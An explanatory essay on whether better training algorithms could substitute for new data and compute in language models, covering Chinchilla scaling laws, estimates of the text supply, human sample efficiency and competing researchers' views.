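# Whether better AI algorithms can substitute for new data and compute

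## Data, compute and algorithms: how they trade off in training

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting it to better predict a very large body of writing. Training requires the writing itself (the data), the arithmetic needed to make the adjustments (the compute), and the design of the model and the procedure that adjusts it (the algorithms). All three have improved together for years, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Some people think the existing data is good enough, because humanity has already written down what an advanced AI would need to know, and that what is missing is a better algorithm for learning from it. Others expect progress to stall without new data or more chips. Much of this disagreement is about quantities that have standard definitions.

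### Pre-training, loss and the cost of a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives an English average of about 0.8 words per token. The model predicts the next token from the preceding ones through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are its parameters, and they store whatever the model keeps from its training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

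Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 means, roughly, that the model gives the right token a probability of 13.5%.

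After each batch of text, the program works backwards through the model to find which way to change each parameter so that the loss falls, then adjusts them all slightly. Kaplan and colleagues typically repeated this 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch. Nobody marks which facts in the text matter. The model learns grammar, chemistry and the plots of novels to the extent that they help it predict the next token. The formulas below do not cover post-training, which comes afterwards and uses demonstrations, feedback and tasks.

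Researchers count the cost of all this in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Kaplan and colleagues give the usual estimate. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so another 4. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Hoffmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full count of operations for six model sizes, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. For Chinchilla it gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. D counts tokens processed, so a second pass over the same text takes as much compute as the first, although it adds no new data.

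### The Chinchilla scaling law

A fixed compute budget forces a choice, because a larger N leaves room for a smaller D. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula for the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several words can reasonably follow most sentences. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. A, B, α and β are just the numbers that made the curve fit.

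The constants first published were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula. Their constants differ for two reasons. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original team's fitting program had also stopped too early, as the team later confirmed. The old constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with its two other estimation methods. The refit also gives about 20.

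| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The fitted values are less precise than their decimals suggest. The standard error on the new B is 1,293, more than half of B's value, though the exponents are precise to about 0.02.

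Putting Chinchilla's own size into the refitted formula shows what a doubling buys:

| | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| N doubled | 0.064 | 0.075 | 1.956 | 2 times as much |
| D doubled | 0.081 | 0.058 | 1.957 | 2 times as much |
| Both doubled | 0.064 | 0.058 | 1.940 | 4 times as much |

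Doubling either model size or training data shrinks its own term in the loss formula by about 22% and doesn't change the other terms. For Chinchilla, the two doublings lower the loss by nearly the same amount because the model is close to the best split of compute between size and data.

Small differences in loss, such as a drop of 0.02, can go with large differences in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 2.00, which is 0.026 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

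*Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula and tests both on training runs left out of the fit. On one collection of runs, the error in extrapolating to larger models fell from 1.48 with the Chinchilla formula to 0.47 with the new one, but the two were nearly level for the most distant extrapolations. The Chinchilla formula is therefore a decent summary of results within a certain range, though other formulas can be more accurate. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies even more narrowly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

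The formula has no term for the algorithm. Hoffmann and colleagues used much the same model design throughout, so the effect of that design is included in the fitted constants. A better algorithm would reduce A or B or raise an exponent, and with a higher exponent its advantage would grow with scale. The fitted exponents are well below one half, the value that theory suggests for simpler cases, and Hoffmann and colleagues urge future methods to raise them. But better text could change the same constants, so a fitted curve alone can't show whether an improvement came from the algorithm or the data. If E really is the unpredictability of the text, no algorithm can achieve a lower loss on that text. The two fits put this floor at 1.69 and 1.82, a difference of about four fifths of the loss that Chinchilla could still have eliminated according to the refit.

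### Two kinds of efficiency

A method is more compute-efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI defines progress in AI software this way in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If a new method matches an old one's performance with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Training with 10^25 FLOP then achieves what used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and researchers call the larger figure "effective compute".

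Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little data a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, whatever the compute.

A training method can improve compute efficiency while worsening data efficiency, or the reverse, though people often conflate the two. Gopher followed the advice of the time, which favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. Chinchilla had about the same compute budget but used about 20 tokens per parameter. According to the refitted formula, a model with 46 billion parameters trained at that ratio, on 910 billion tokens, would match Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute but three times the text.

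Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. They made many passes over the text and used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that makes it harder for a model to memorise its data. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, so no real training run could achieve the full gain. Even a single model of 300 million parameters making 16 passes over the text uses about 480 times as much compute as the 20-to-1 rule would assign to 200 million tokens, and the method requires several such models.

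Compute can replace some data without any new method. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. By the refitted formula, a model with twice Chinchilla's parameters could match its loss with about 43% less text and about 13% more compute. Further increases in size save less text for the compute they add, because the formula's data term doesn't shrink as the model grows.

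### The strong claim

The strong claim is that humanity has already recorded its essential knowledge, and that better algorithms alone, without more data or compute, can turn this record into far more capable AI. It is really three claims:

1. The knowledge that matters is in the record.
2. Some algorithm can extract it and make it usable.
3. That algorithm needs no more data and no more compute than developers already have.

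These claims can fail separately, though people tend to accept or reject them together. An advanced AI may need knowledge that isn't in the record, such as a surgeon's feel for tissue or the experiments that a laboratory tried and never published. In that case, even a perfect reader of the record would fall short. Or the knowledge might all be there, scattered over thousands of papers, with no workable method for putting it together. Or such a method might exist but require an enormous amount of compute. Kim and colleagues showed a small version of this last possibility when they got more out of a fixed text by using more compute.

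The claim that better algorithms can substitute for new data and compute is strong because it allows no increase in either. This also makes much of the usual evidence hard to apply. A compute-equivalent gain is measured at fixed performance, but the amount of data can vary. By that measure, the move from Gopher to Chinchilla was an algorithmic success, but it depended on having several times more text.

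The word "data" is also ambiguous, because models can now write training text for other models. This synthetic data adds no new observations of the world, but it takes compute to produce, and models train on it like any other text. A defender of the strong claim can call this an algorithm, while a critic can call it more data.

### How much text there is, and why the answer matters

Villalobos and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of the supply of text. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of plain text on a page to get roughly 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is poor, and they judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Training on the good part repeatedly can increase its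 effective size by a factor of up to 5. After both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. Private messages and closed platforms hold more text, perhaps enough to delay a shortage by a year and a half, but using it would be a serious breach of privacy.

The effective stock of text for training language models grows slowly, by between 0 and 10% a year. Training sets have been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year according to Villalobos and colleagues, and by 3.7 according to Epoch AI's tracking. Villalobos and colleagues projected that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or 2027 if developers train on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter. These dates may be unreliable, because the 2022 version of the same analysis projected that high-quality text would run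 out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues revised that date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text works as well as curated collections, and that several passes over the same data do little harm.

Forecasts of AI rely on trends in its inputs, which are growing at very different speeds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 times the compute requires about 2.2 times the text every year, but the stock of text grows by at most a tenth a year. If the strong claim is right, this gap hardly matters. Capabilities could keep rising with existing text and chips, very capable systems could arrive sooner than the compute trend suggests, and other developers could catch up cheaply once they learned the method. If the claim is wrong about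 compute, progress will remain tied to chips and electricity. If it fails because the existing written record is insufficient, progress will depend on how fast someone can gather what nobody has written down, which trends in compute and web text don't measure.

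## The case that better algorithms would be enough

No well-known person seems to defend the whole of the strong claim. The case for it combines narrower arguments, and most of the people who make those arguments reject some other part of the claim. The combined argument is roughly that people become competent adults after hearing and reading a tiny fraction of the text that a language model trains on, so there must be a way of learning that gets far more out of each page. An AI that learned this way, and read everything instead of one lifetime's worth, might understand the whole written record about as well as an expert understands one field. Developers already have the text, and since the human brain runs on about 20 watts, they may already have enough computing power too.

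### The gap between people and language models

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (later retitled *The data black hole at the center of AI*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that is about 210 million words, or about 260 million tokens at 0.8 words per token. Patel uses a round 200 million. He puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

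| Model's training set | Multiple of a person's 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |

Patel's "close to a million fold" therefore comes from the upper part of his range. A training set of 200 trillion tokens would use two thirds of the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. But the argument is about as strong if the gap is 50,000-fold.

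Patel finds similar gaps outside language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience count as training. People can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations without getting robots to do complex, open-ended work.

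Some of the gap in language comes from breadth. Nobody who has taken in 200 million tokens knows tax law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar, while a frontier model covers all three in some depth. If a model had the combined knowledge of 1,000 specialists whose knowledge didn't overlap, the gap per specialist would be 50- to 500-fold. Real specialists share most of their education, so the correction for breadth is probably smaller than 1,000-fold.

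Patel does not advocate the strong claim. He doubts that developers have made much progress on data efficiency in recent years, and credits most of the improvement in AI to more and better data. His comparison supports the weaker claim that a much more data-efficient learner is possible, since humans already learn that efficiently.

### Whether evolution supplied the missing data

The usual objection is that a baby doesn't start from nothing. Evolution has shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, and the lives and deaths of a person's ancestors could count as training data. On this view, people look efficient only because most of their training happened before they were born.

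Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that training. He counts its roughly 3 billion letters as 3 gigabytes, but each is one of four possible letters and needs only two bits, so the total is about 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Patel puts current frontier models in the terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections that change as a person learns. The genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so it can't specify them individually.

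The genome also can't make up for much missing text. A person's 200 million tokens would take up about 800 megabytes as plain text, and counting every letter of the genome as extra reading would only about double that total.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares the genome to source code in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. In his view, evolution wrote a learning program that each person runs over a lifetime. Patel similarly thinks that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, meaning the goals that the brain's learning works towards.

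This answers only one version of the objection. The genome's size limits how much evolution could pass down, but not how much trial and error it took to produce the genome. A short program can be extremely hard to discover. Researchers can reason about designs, which evolution couldn't, so they might find a shortcut. But the genome argument doesn't rule out that they would need a search that takes more compute than anyone has.

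A better reply is that people also learn skills too recent for evolution to have shaped, such as mathematics and programming. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in an interview with Patel in November 2025. Evolution could explain why people are good at seeing and walking, but people learn these newer skills quickly and reliably too, which suggested to Sutskever that they have a better learning algorithm. Patel adds that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have, even after pre-training.

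Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea of a missing algorithm. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), lists experiments in which neural networks learn about as fast as people or animals once the starting conditions are similar. One of them, by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, used a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids monsters and collects a key. When the researchers redrew the game so that none of these things looked familiar, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. This suggests that much of their apparent learning speed in the original game came from prior knowledge.

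But people learn about keys and ladders during their own lives, from the same 200 million tokens and whatever else they see and do. Dubey's result is a good reason to distrust comparisons that count only the hours spent on a new task, such as 20 hours of driving, but it does much less to explain the gap over a whole lifetime. Branwen treats the combination of enormous training sets and respectable results in narrow comparisons as an unresolved contradiction.

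### The senses and the size of the brain

Words are a small part of what people take in. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years of waking hours, that is about 470 terabytes. At two bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens of text come to 200 terabytes. By this count, a person gets more data than a language model does, rather than less.

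Branwen thinks raw bits are the wrong measure because sensory input is repetitive. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. He notes that attempts to measure the content of images, video or sound usually reduce them to a few hundred or thousand tokens, and that small models learn this kind of data easily. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses up to adulthood. If a person takes in 10 to 100 billion tokens and a model trains on 10 to 100 trillion, the gap falls to a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

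Both writers also point to people who are blind or deaf. Patel says they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Branwen, more carefully, says their language skills often suffer while their ability to solve unfamiliar problems often remains normal. Either way, vision can't be what makes people intelligent, although it supplies most of the raw bits they take in. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, which is doubtful because a deaf child who grows up among fluent signers gets a full language by sight.

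Another possible explanation is that the brain is just bigger. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a 5-trillion-parameter model, which is Patel's rough figure for the frontier, and larger models need less text. The Chinchilla formula shows how much less they could need. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss included a penalty of 0.081 for its limited size and 0.075 for its limited data. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could match Chinchilla's loss with a data penalty of 0.156. It would reach that with about 190 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of Chinchilla's training data. Patel, using the original constants, estimates that it would need about a tenth as much data as Chinchilla. He concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

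That shows only that scaling up the ordinary training recipe can't close the gap. Branwen proposes instead training an enormous network on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, for relatively few steps and with very large adjustments at each step. He hopes this would move the network past solutions that merely memorise the data to ones that generalise, though he rates the idea "unlikely".

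By the 6ND rule, training a network with 100 trillion parameters on a single pass through 200 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what Chinchilla used. Human-like data efficiency therefore wouldn't have to take more compute if a training method existed that made one pass enough, but nobody has demonstrated one.

### What happens when models get a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition in which research teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. This is roughly the amount of language a child encounters. If someone had already found an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child, it ought to do well here.

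*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best results came from changes to the model's design or training objective, rather than from showing models easy text before hard text, which many teams tried. Some entries beat baselines that included the previous year's winner, both in the 10-million-word category and in a new category where a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback. The results in the new category are less relevant to data efficiency than they seem, because the permitted larger models included versions of Llama 3.1, which was trained on trillions of tokens.

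Some of the challenge's tests require extra training on each task. The organisers considered replacing that training with a prompt containing no worked examples, but decided against it because models trained on so little text don't develop a robust ability to learn from a prompt. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanisms for this ability develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times what 100 million words provide. People seem to be good at picking up new tasks quickly, but current models apparently need a great deal of text before they can do it reliably from a prompt.

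*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the best models from the challenge and related work. These models generally performed worse than people on tests of grammar. The most common test gives a model two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The training conditions were not especially strict. Most of the models read their text 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. In the second challenge, only about 10% of the winning model's text was speech directed at children, and much of the rest was educational web pages and synthetic text.

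This is evidence against the right algorithm already being available, but only weak evidence about whether one exists, because academic teams work with very small networks. The organisers' main baseline for the 100-million-word category had about 120 million parameters, around a millionth of the number of synapses in a brain. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese but keeps the same word limits.

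### How little evidence an ideal reasoner would need

People may be far from the limit of data efficiency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, illustrated this with the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flash in a pattern that encodes pictures from another universe. The pictures arrive so slowly that humanity has years to think about each one, and scientists work out much of the other universe's physics from a handful of them. Yudkowsky argues that even these scientists fall far short of what is theoretically possible with the same evidence.

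The theory behind this is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of inference. The reasoner considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives a program of K bits an initial weight of 2^−K, so simpler explanations start with more weight. One bit of informative evidence can eliminate half of the remaining weight, so in the best case about K bits are enough to identify a program K bits long. If the rules of some subject fitted into 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte of ideal evidence would identify them. By comparison, the 200 million tokens of a human childhood come to more than 6 billion bits.

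For the strong claim, this is encouraging about data but very discouraging about compute. Even if checking a program took a single operation, all of Chinchilla's training compute would only cover programs of up to 78 bits, or about ten characters of code. Each further bit doubles the work, and no computer can carry out the full method. A practical algorithm has to find good explanations without trying them all, and the ideal doesn't show how to do that. Inference also can't recover an arbitrary fact that left no trace in the evidence, such as a stranger's date of birth.

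### Whether an efficient learner would work everywhere

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues against the worry that a much more efficient algorithm, found by experimenting inside a data centre, might work only on the tasks researchers had tested it on. He distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, used the same learning algorithm to master both. Researchers designed the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling agents. Similarly, humans can learn string theory even though their ability to learn evolved for life on the savannah.

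Davidson expects AI systems to take over AI research and then discover an algorithm that lets an AI learn a job from no more examples than a person needs, perhaps fewer. He thinks companies could gather those examples within months.

Davidson's examples show that learning algorithms can be general, but only human learning shows that they can be data-efficient as well. AlphaZero had to start again for each game and play tens of millions of games against itself, with perfect knowledge of the rules. Its algorithm also needs games in which nothing is hidden, which rules out poker. The Transformer works on many kinds of data but needs a lot of it. Davidson's argument therefore relies on the same existence proof as Patel's.

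Davidson doesn't fully accept the strong claim either. He expects developers to keep scaling up until AI matches human researchers. His efficient learner would still need new examples from each line of work, so he doesn't assume the existing record is enough. He also concedes that a shortage of compute could very plausibly stop the process if better algorithms only help in larger training runs.

### A method that needs hardly any compute

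Byrnes makes the strongest claim about compute. In the first part of *Foom & Doom* (2025), he guesses that training and running an AI with human-level ability and speed would take only about "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a good home computer. He bases this guess largely on his views about what the brain computes. He expects a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain, by building a model of the world and planning with it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he adds that this kind of AI wouldn't rely on training data for its capabilities, and that its low compute needs would let researchers test ideas very quickly.

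He thinks the large gain would come from switching to a different method, so he doesn't extrapolate from today's models. In his view, researchers usually approach the limits of a given method fairly fast, and he reads the history of language models as mild support for that.

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. At 10^15, the middle of the range, 18 waking years add up to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat less than Chinchilla's training run. A gaming chip performs about 10^14 FLOP per second, so it would take more than a century to do that much computation, but only a little over a year to match the total at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. On these rough numbers, it seems quite reasonable that a data centre has enough compute to match a human upbringing. A single gaming chip would be enough only if the lowest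 estimate is right and it runs a brain-like algorithm, which nobody has written.

If Byrnes is right, the amount of text and the number of chips matter very little. But his AI would get its abilities mostly by learning for itself, much as people do, rather than by encoding existing text better.

### Sutskever's age of research

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that AI researchers looked for new ideas from 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled up one recipe from 2020 to 2025. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, and he noted that the supply of pre-training data is finite. He concluded that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

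Sutskever also argued that finding a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs, and the experiments that introduced the Transformer used no more than 64. These examples are good evidence that a discovery can be made with little compute, but much weaker evidence that it can be exploited with little compute, because the Transformer became important once companies trained it with vastly more compute and text. Sutskever also has a stake in this argument, since his company has far less compute than OpenAI or Google.

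His view is further from the strong claim than the slogan suggests. He described a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The algorithm would make it an excellent student, but it would still have to learn the job by doing it.

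## The case that data, experience or compute set the limit

Sutskever's brilliant student would still have to learn a job. Many researchers think that this learning, and what it requires, matters more than how bright the student is. Some credit nearly all past progress to new datasets. Others think an AI must gather experience of its own, or that computing power determines which methods succeed. Another possibility, raised in a 2008 debate, is that intelligence is mostly a huge stock of learned detail with no master algorithm behind it. These views conflict with different parts of the strong claim.

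### New datasets and old ideas

Jack Morris, a machine learning researcher, argues that data sets the limit in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), an essay reprinted in the magazine Freethink. He counts four breakthroughs that led to today's language models, each of which let developers train models on a source of data they hadn't used at scale before.

| Breakthrough | Morris's date | New source of data |
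|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (AlexNet) | 2012 | ImageNet, a large database of labelled images |
| Transformers and the first large language models | 2017–2018 | The text of the web |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2022 | People's judgements of which answers are better |
| Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1) | 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that check a model's output |

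Morris says the ideas behind all four breakthroughs are old. The pre-training loss goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, and he traces the kind that developers now use to 1992. He expects the next breakthrough to come from another neglected source of data, perhaps video or the sensors on robots.

Morris denies that a better algorithm could get much more out of the text developers already have. His main evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adapting a state-space model, a rival to the Transformer, to do the same job as BERT, Google's text model from 2018. It performed about as well as BERT when both were trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits how well a model can perform, and that no improvement in the model can raise that limit.

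Two designs performing equally well is weak evidence for that conclusion, since both may be equally far below the limit. Kim and colleagues got much more out of a fixed body of text than standard training does, though only by using far more compute.

Alexander Wissner-Gross had made a similar argument in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), which compared the ages of the algorithms and datasets behind famous AI results. On average, the algorithm was about 18 years old at the time of the result and the dataset less than 3. He suggested that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold. The dates suggest that good ideas often sat unused until something else arrived, but that could have been faster chips. AlexNet, whose basic design came from the 1980s, needed GPUs as well as the ImageNet dataset.

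Patel also argues that laggards would find it harder to catch up if secret training tricks drove most of the progress. Epoch AI found that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A developer can train on a rival model's answers, but it can't learn the rival's training tricks that way. However, tricks also spread through published papers and through staff who change jobs, and Morris himself describes AI research as an unusually open exchange of findings.

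The usual reply to Morris is that each dataset was useless until someone found a method for it. He says as much when he writes that AlexNet and the Transformer "unlocked" their data. The web was already enormous in 2010, years before the Transformer. Compilers had been checking programs for decades, but a model can't learn much from a compiler until it writes some programs that work. Human feedback fits this reply less neatly, because the method existed years before its big success. Morris dates it to 2022, but Paul Christiano and colleagues published a version of it in 2017.

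Morris answers that if nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers might have made do with an older design such as the LSTM, which reads text one token after another, or found something else. That may be true, but a substitute that needed many times the compute might have been useless on the chips of 2018. A method can matter a great deal just by making a dataset practical to train on.

Davidson's essay for Forethought raises a different objection to the data-first view. He defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so forecasts that extrapolate it don't assume a growing supply of data. This objection holds only if the measured trend includes both savings, but the standard measure also counts methods that save compute by using more text, as Chinchilla did.

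Video would complicate the argument for both sides, because people have already recorded it. Morris cites an estimate that users upload 500 hours to YouTube every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. Even if every hour were filled with speech at 9,000 words an hour, a year's uploads would contain only about 3 trillion tokens of speech, or 1% of the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Any large gain would have to come from the pictures and sounds. A defender of the strong claim could fairly count YouTube as part of humanity's record, but it would be hard to argue that training on it requires no new data.

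### Learning beyond the record

David Silver led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that existing human data doesn't contain everything an advanced AI will need. Imitating people can make an AI competent at many things, they say, but it can't supply theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented. They also think that most of the data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used for training, or soon will be.

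"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that AI systems should produce their own data by acting and observing the results, because any fixed procedure for writing synthetic data would soon fall behind an improving model. Experience can become more demanding as the model gets better. The paper's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs.

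AlphaProof is only partial evidence against the strong claim. Its extra proofs came from computation and required no observation of the world, so they count against the part about needing no more compute, but hardly at all against the part about the knowledge already being there. Medicine or materials science would test the second part better, because the answers in those fields depend on what happens in a patient or a furnace.

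Silver and Sutton also argue that an AI that learns only from human data can inherit people's mistakes. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an AI without that contact with reality would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

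The argument is convincing for the earliest case, since a Bronze Age library contained very few measurements that could have corrected its errors. Today's scientific record, by contrast, includes the results of millions of experiments, along with papers that contradict each other, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of it. An AI that had read much more would probably notice some errors and unexplored connections without any new experiments. How far it could get depends on the field.

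The strong claim also requires only "far more capable AI", which is a lower standard than the superhuman intelligence Silver and Sutton have in mind. An AI that matched the best living specialist in every field would be far more capable than any person, and it wouldn't need to discover anything new. Reading might not be enough to match surgeons, though, if much of their skill isn't recorded.

Human ratings impose another limit, according to Silver and Sutton. If an expert rates an AI's cake recipes before anyone bakes them, the AI is rewarded only for recipes that the expert expects to be good. It can find recipes the expert would have rejected if people instead eat the cakes and report whether they liked them. Silver and Sutton call this feedback from eaters a grounded reward, and they suggest many others, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material.

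Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the field had reasons to move away from learning by experience. Earlier systems mastered Go and video games in simulators with clear rules and scores, but the approach didn't carry over to messy real problems. Human text then gave AI a breadth that game-playing systems never had. Silver and Sutton think that current technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation for combining that breadth with learning from experience. They still consider algorithms important, but want ones that learn from a different source.

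OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* objects to a stronger position that Sutton took in an interview with Patel, where he argued that language models are on the wrong path because babies and animals don't learn by imitation. It replies that human records save an extraordinary amount of computation, and that an AI that ignored them would have to rediscover knowledge that has already accumulated through evolution and culture. AlphaProof fits this reply quite well, since it began with human proofs. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had a perfect simulator.

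If Silver and Sutton are right, progress may be slow in some fields even with better algorithms. They note that a new drug still needs trials, which take time. Reed (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* about AI that improves itself inside a laboratory. Such an AI could raise its benchmark scores and seem to approach superintelligence while learning little that works elsewhere. Reed concludes that new abilities will arrive about as fast as companies can deploy AI and collect data from real use. Davidson thinks a laboratory could avoid this problem by checking its systems on some real-world tasks during development. That would work if a modest sample of tasks is enough to reveal the failures, but nobody can know this in advance.

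Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from Experience* (2026) puts the company's reported seed funding at about $1 billion, which would be a record for a European start-up.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) had made a different argument six years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that, over the history of AI, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation. Over a project of a few years, researchers' computing power is roughly fixed, so they improve their system by adding what they know about the subject. This helps at first but later holds them back, and a simpler method that can use the newly cheaper computation overtakes theirs.

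Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, but also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. In vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later neural networks learned what to look for.

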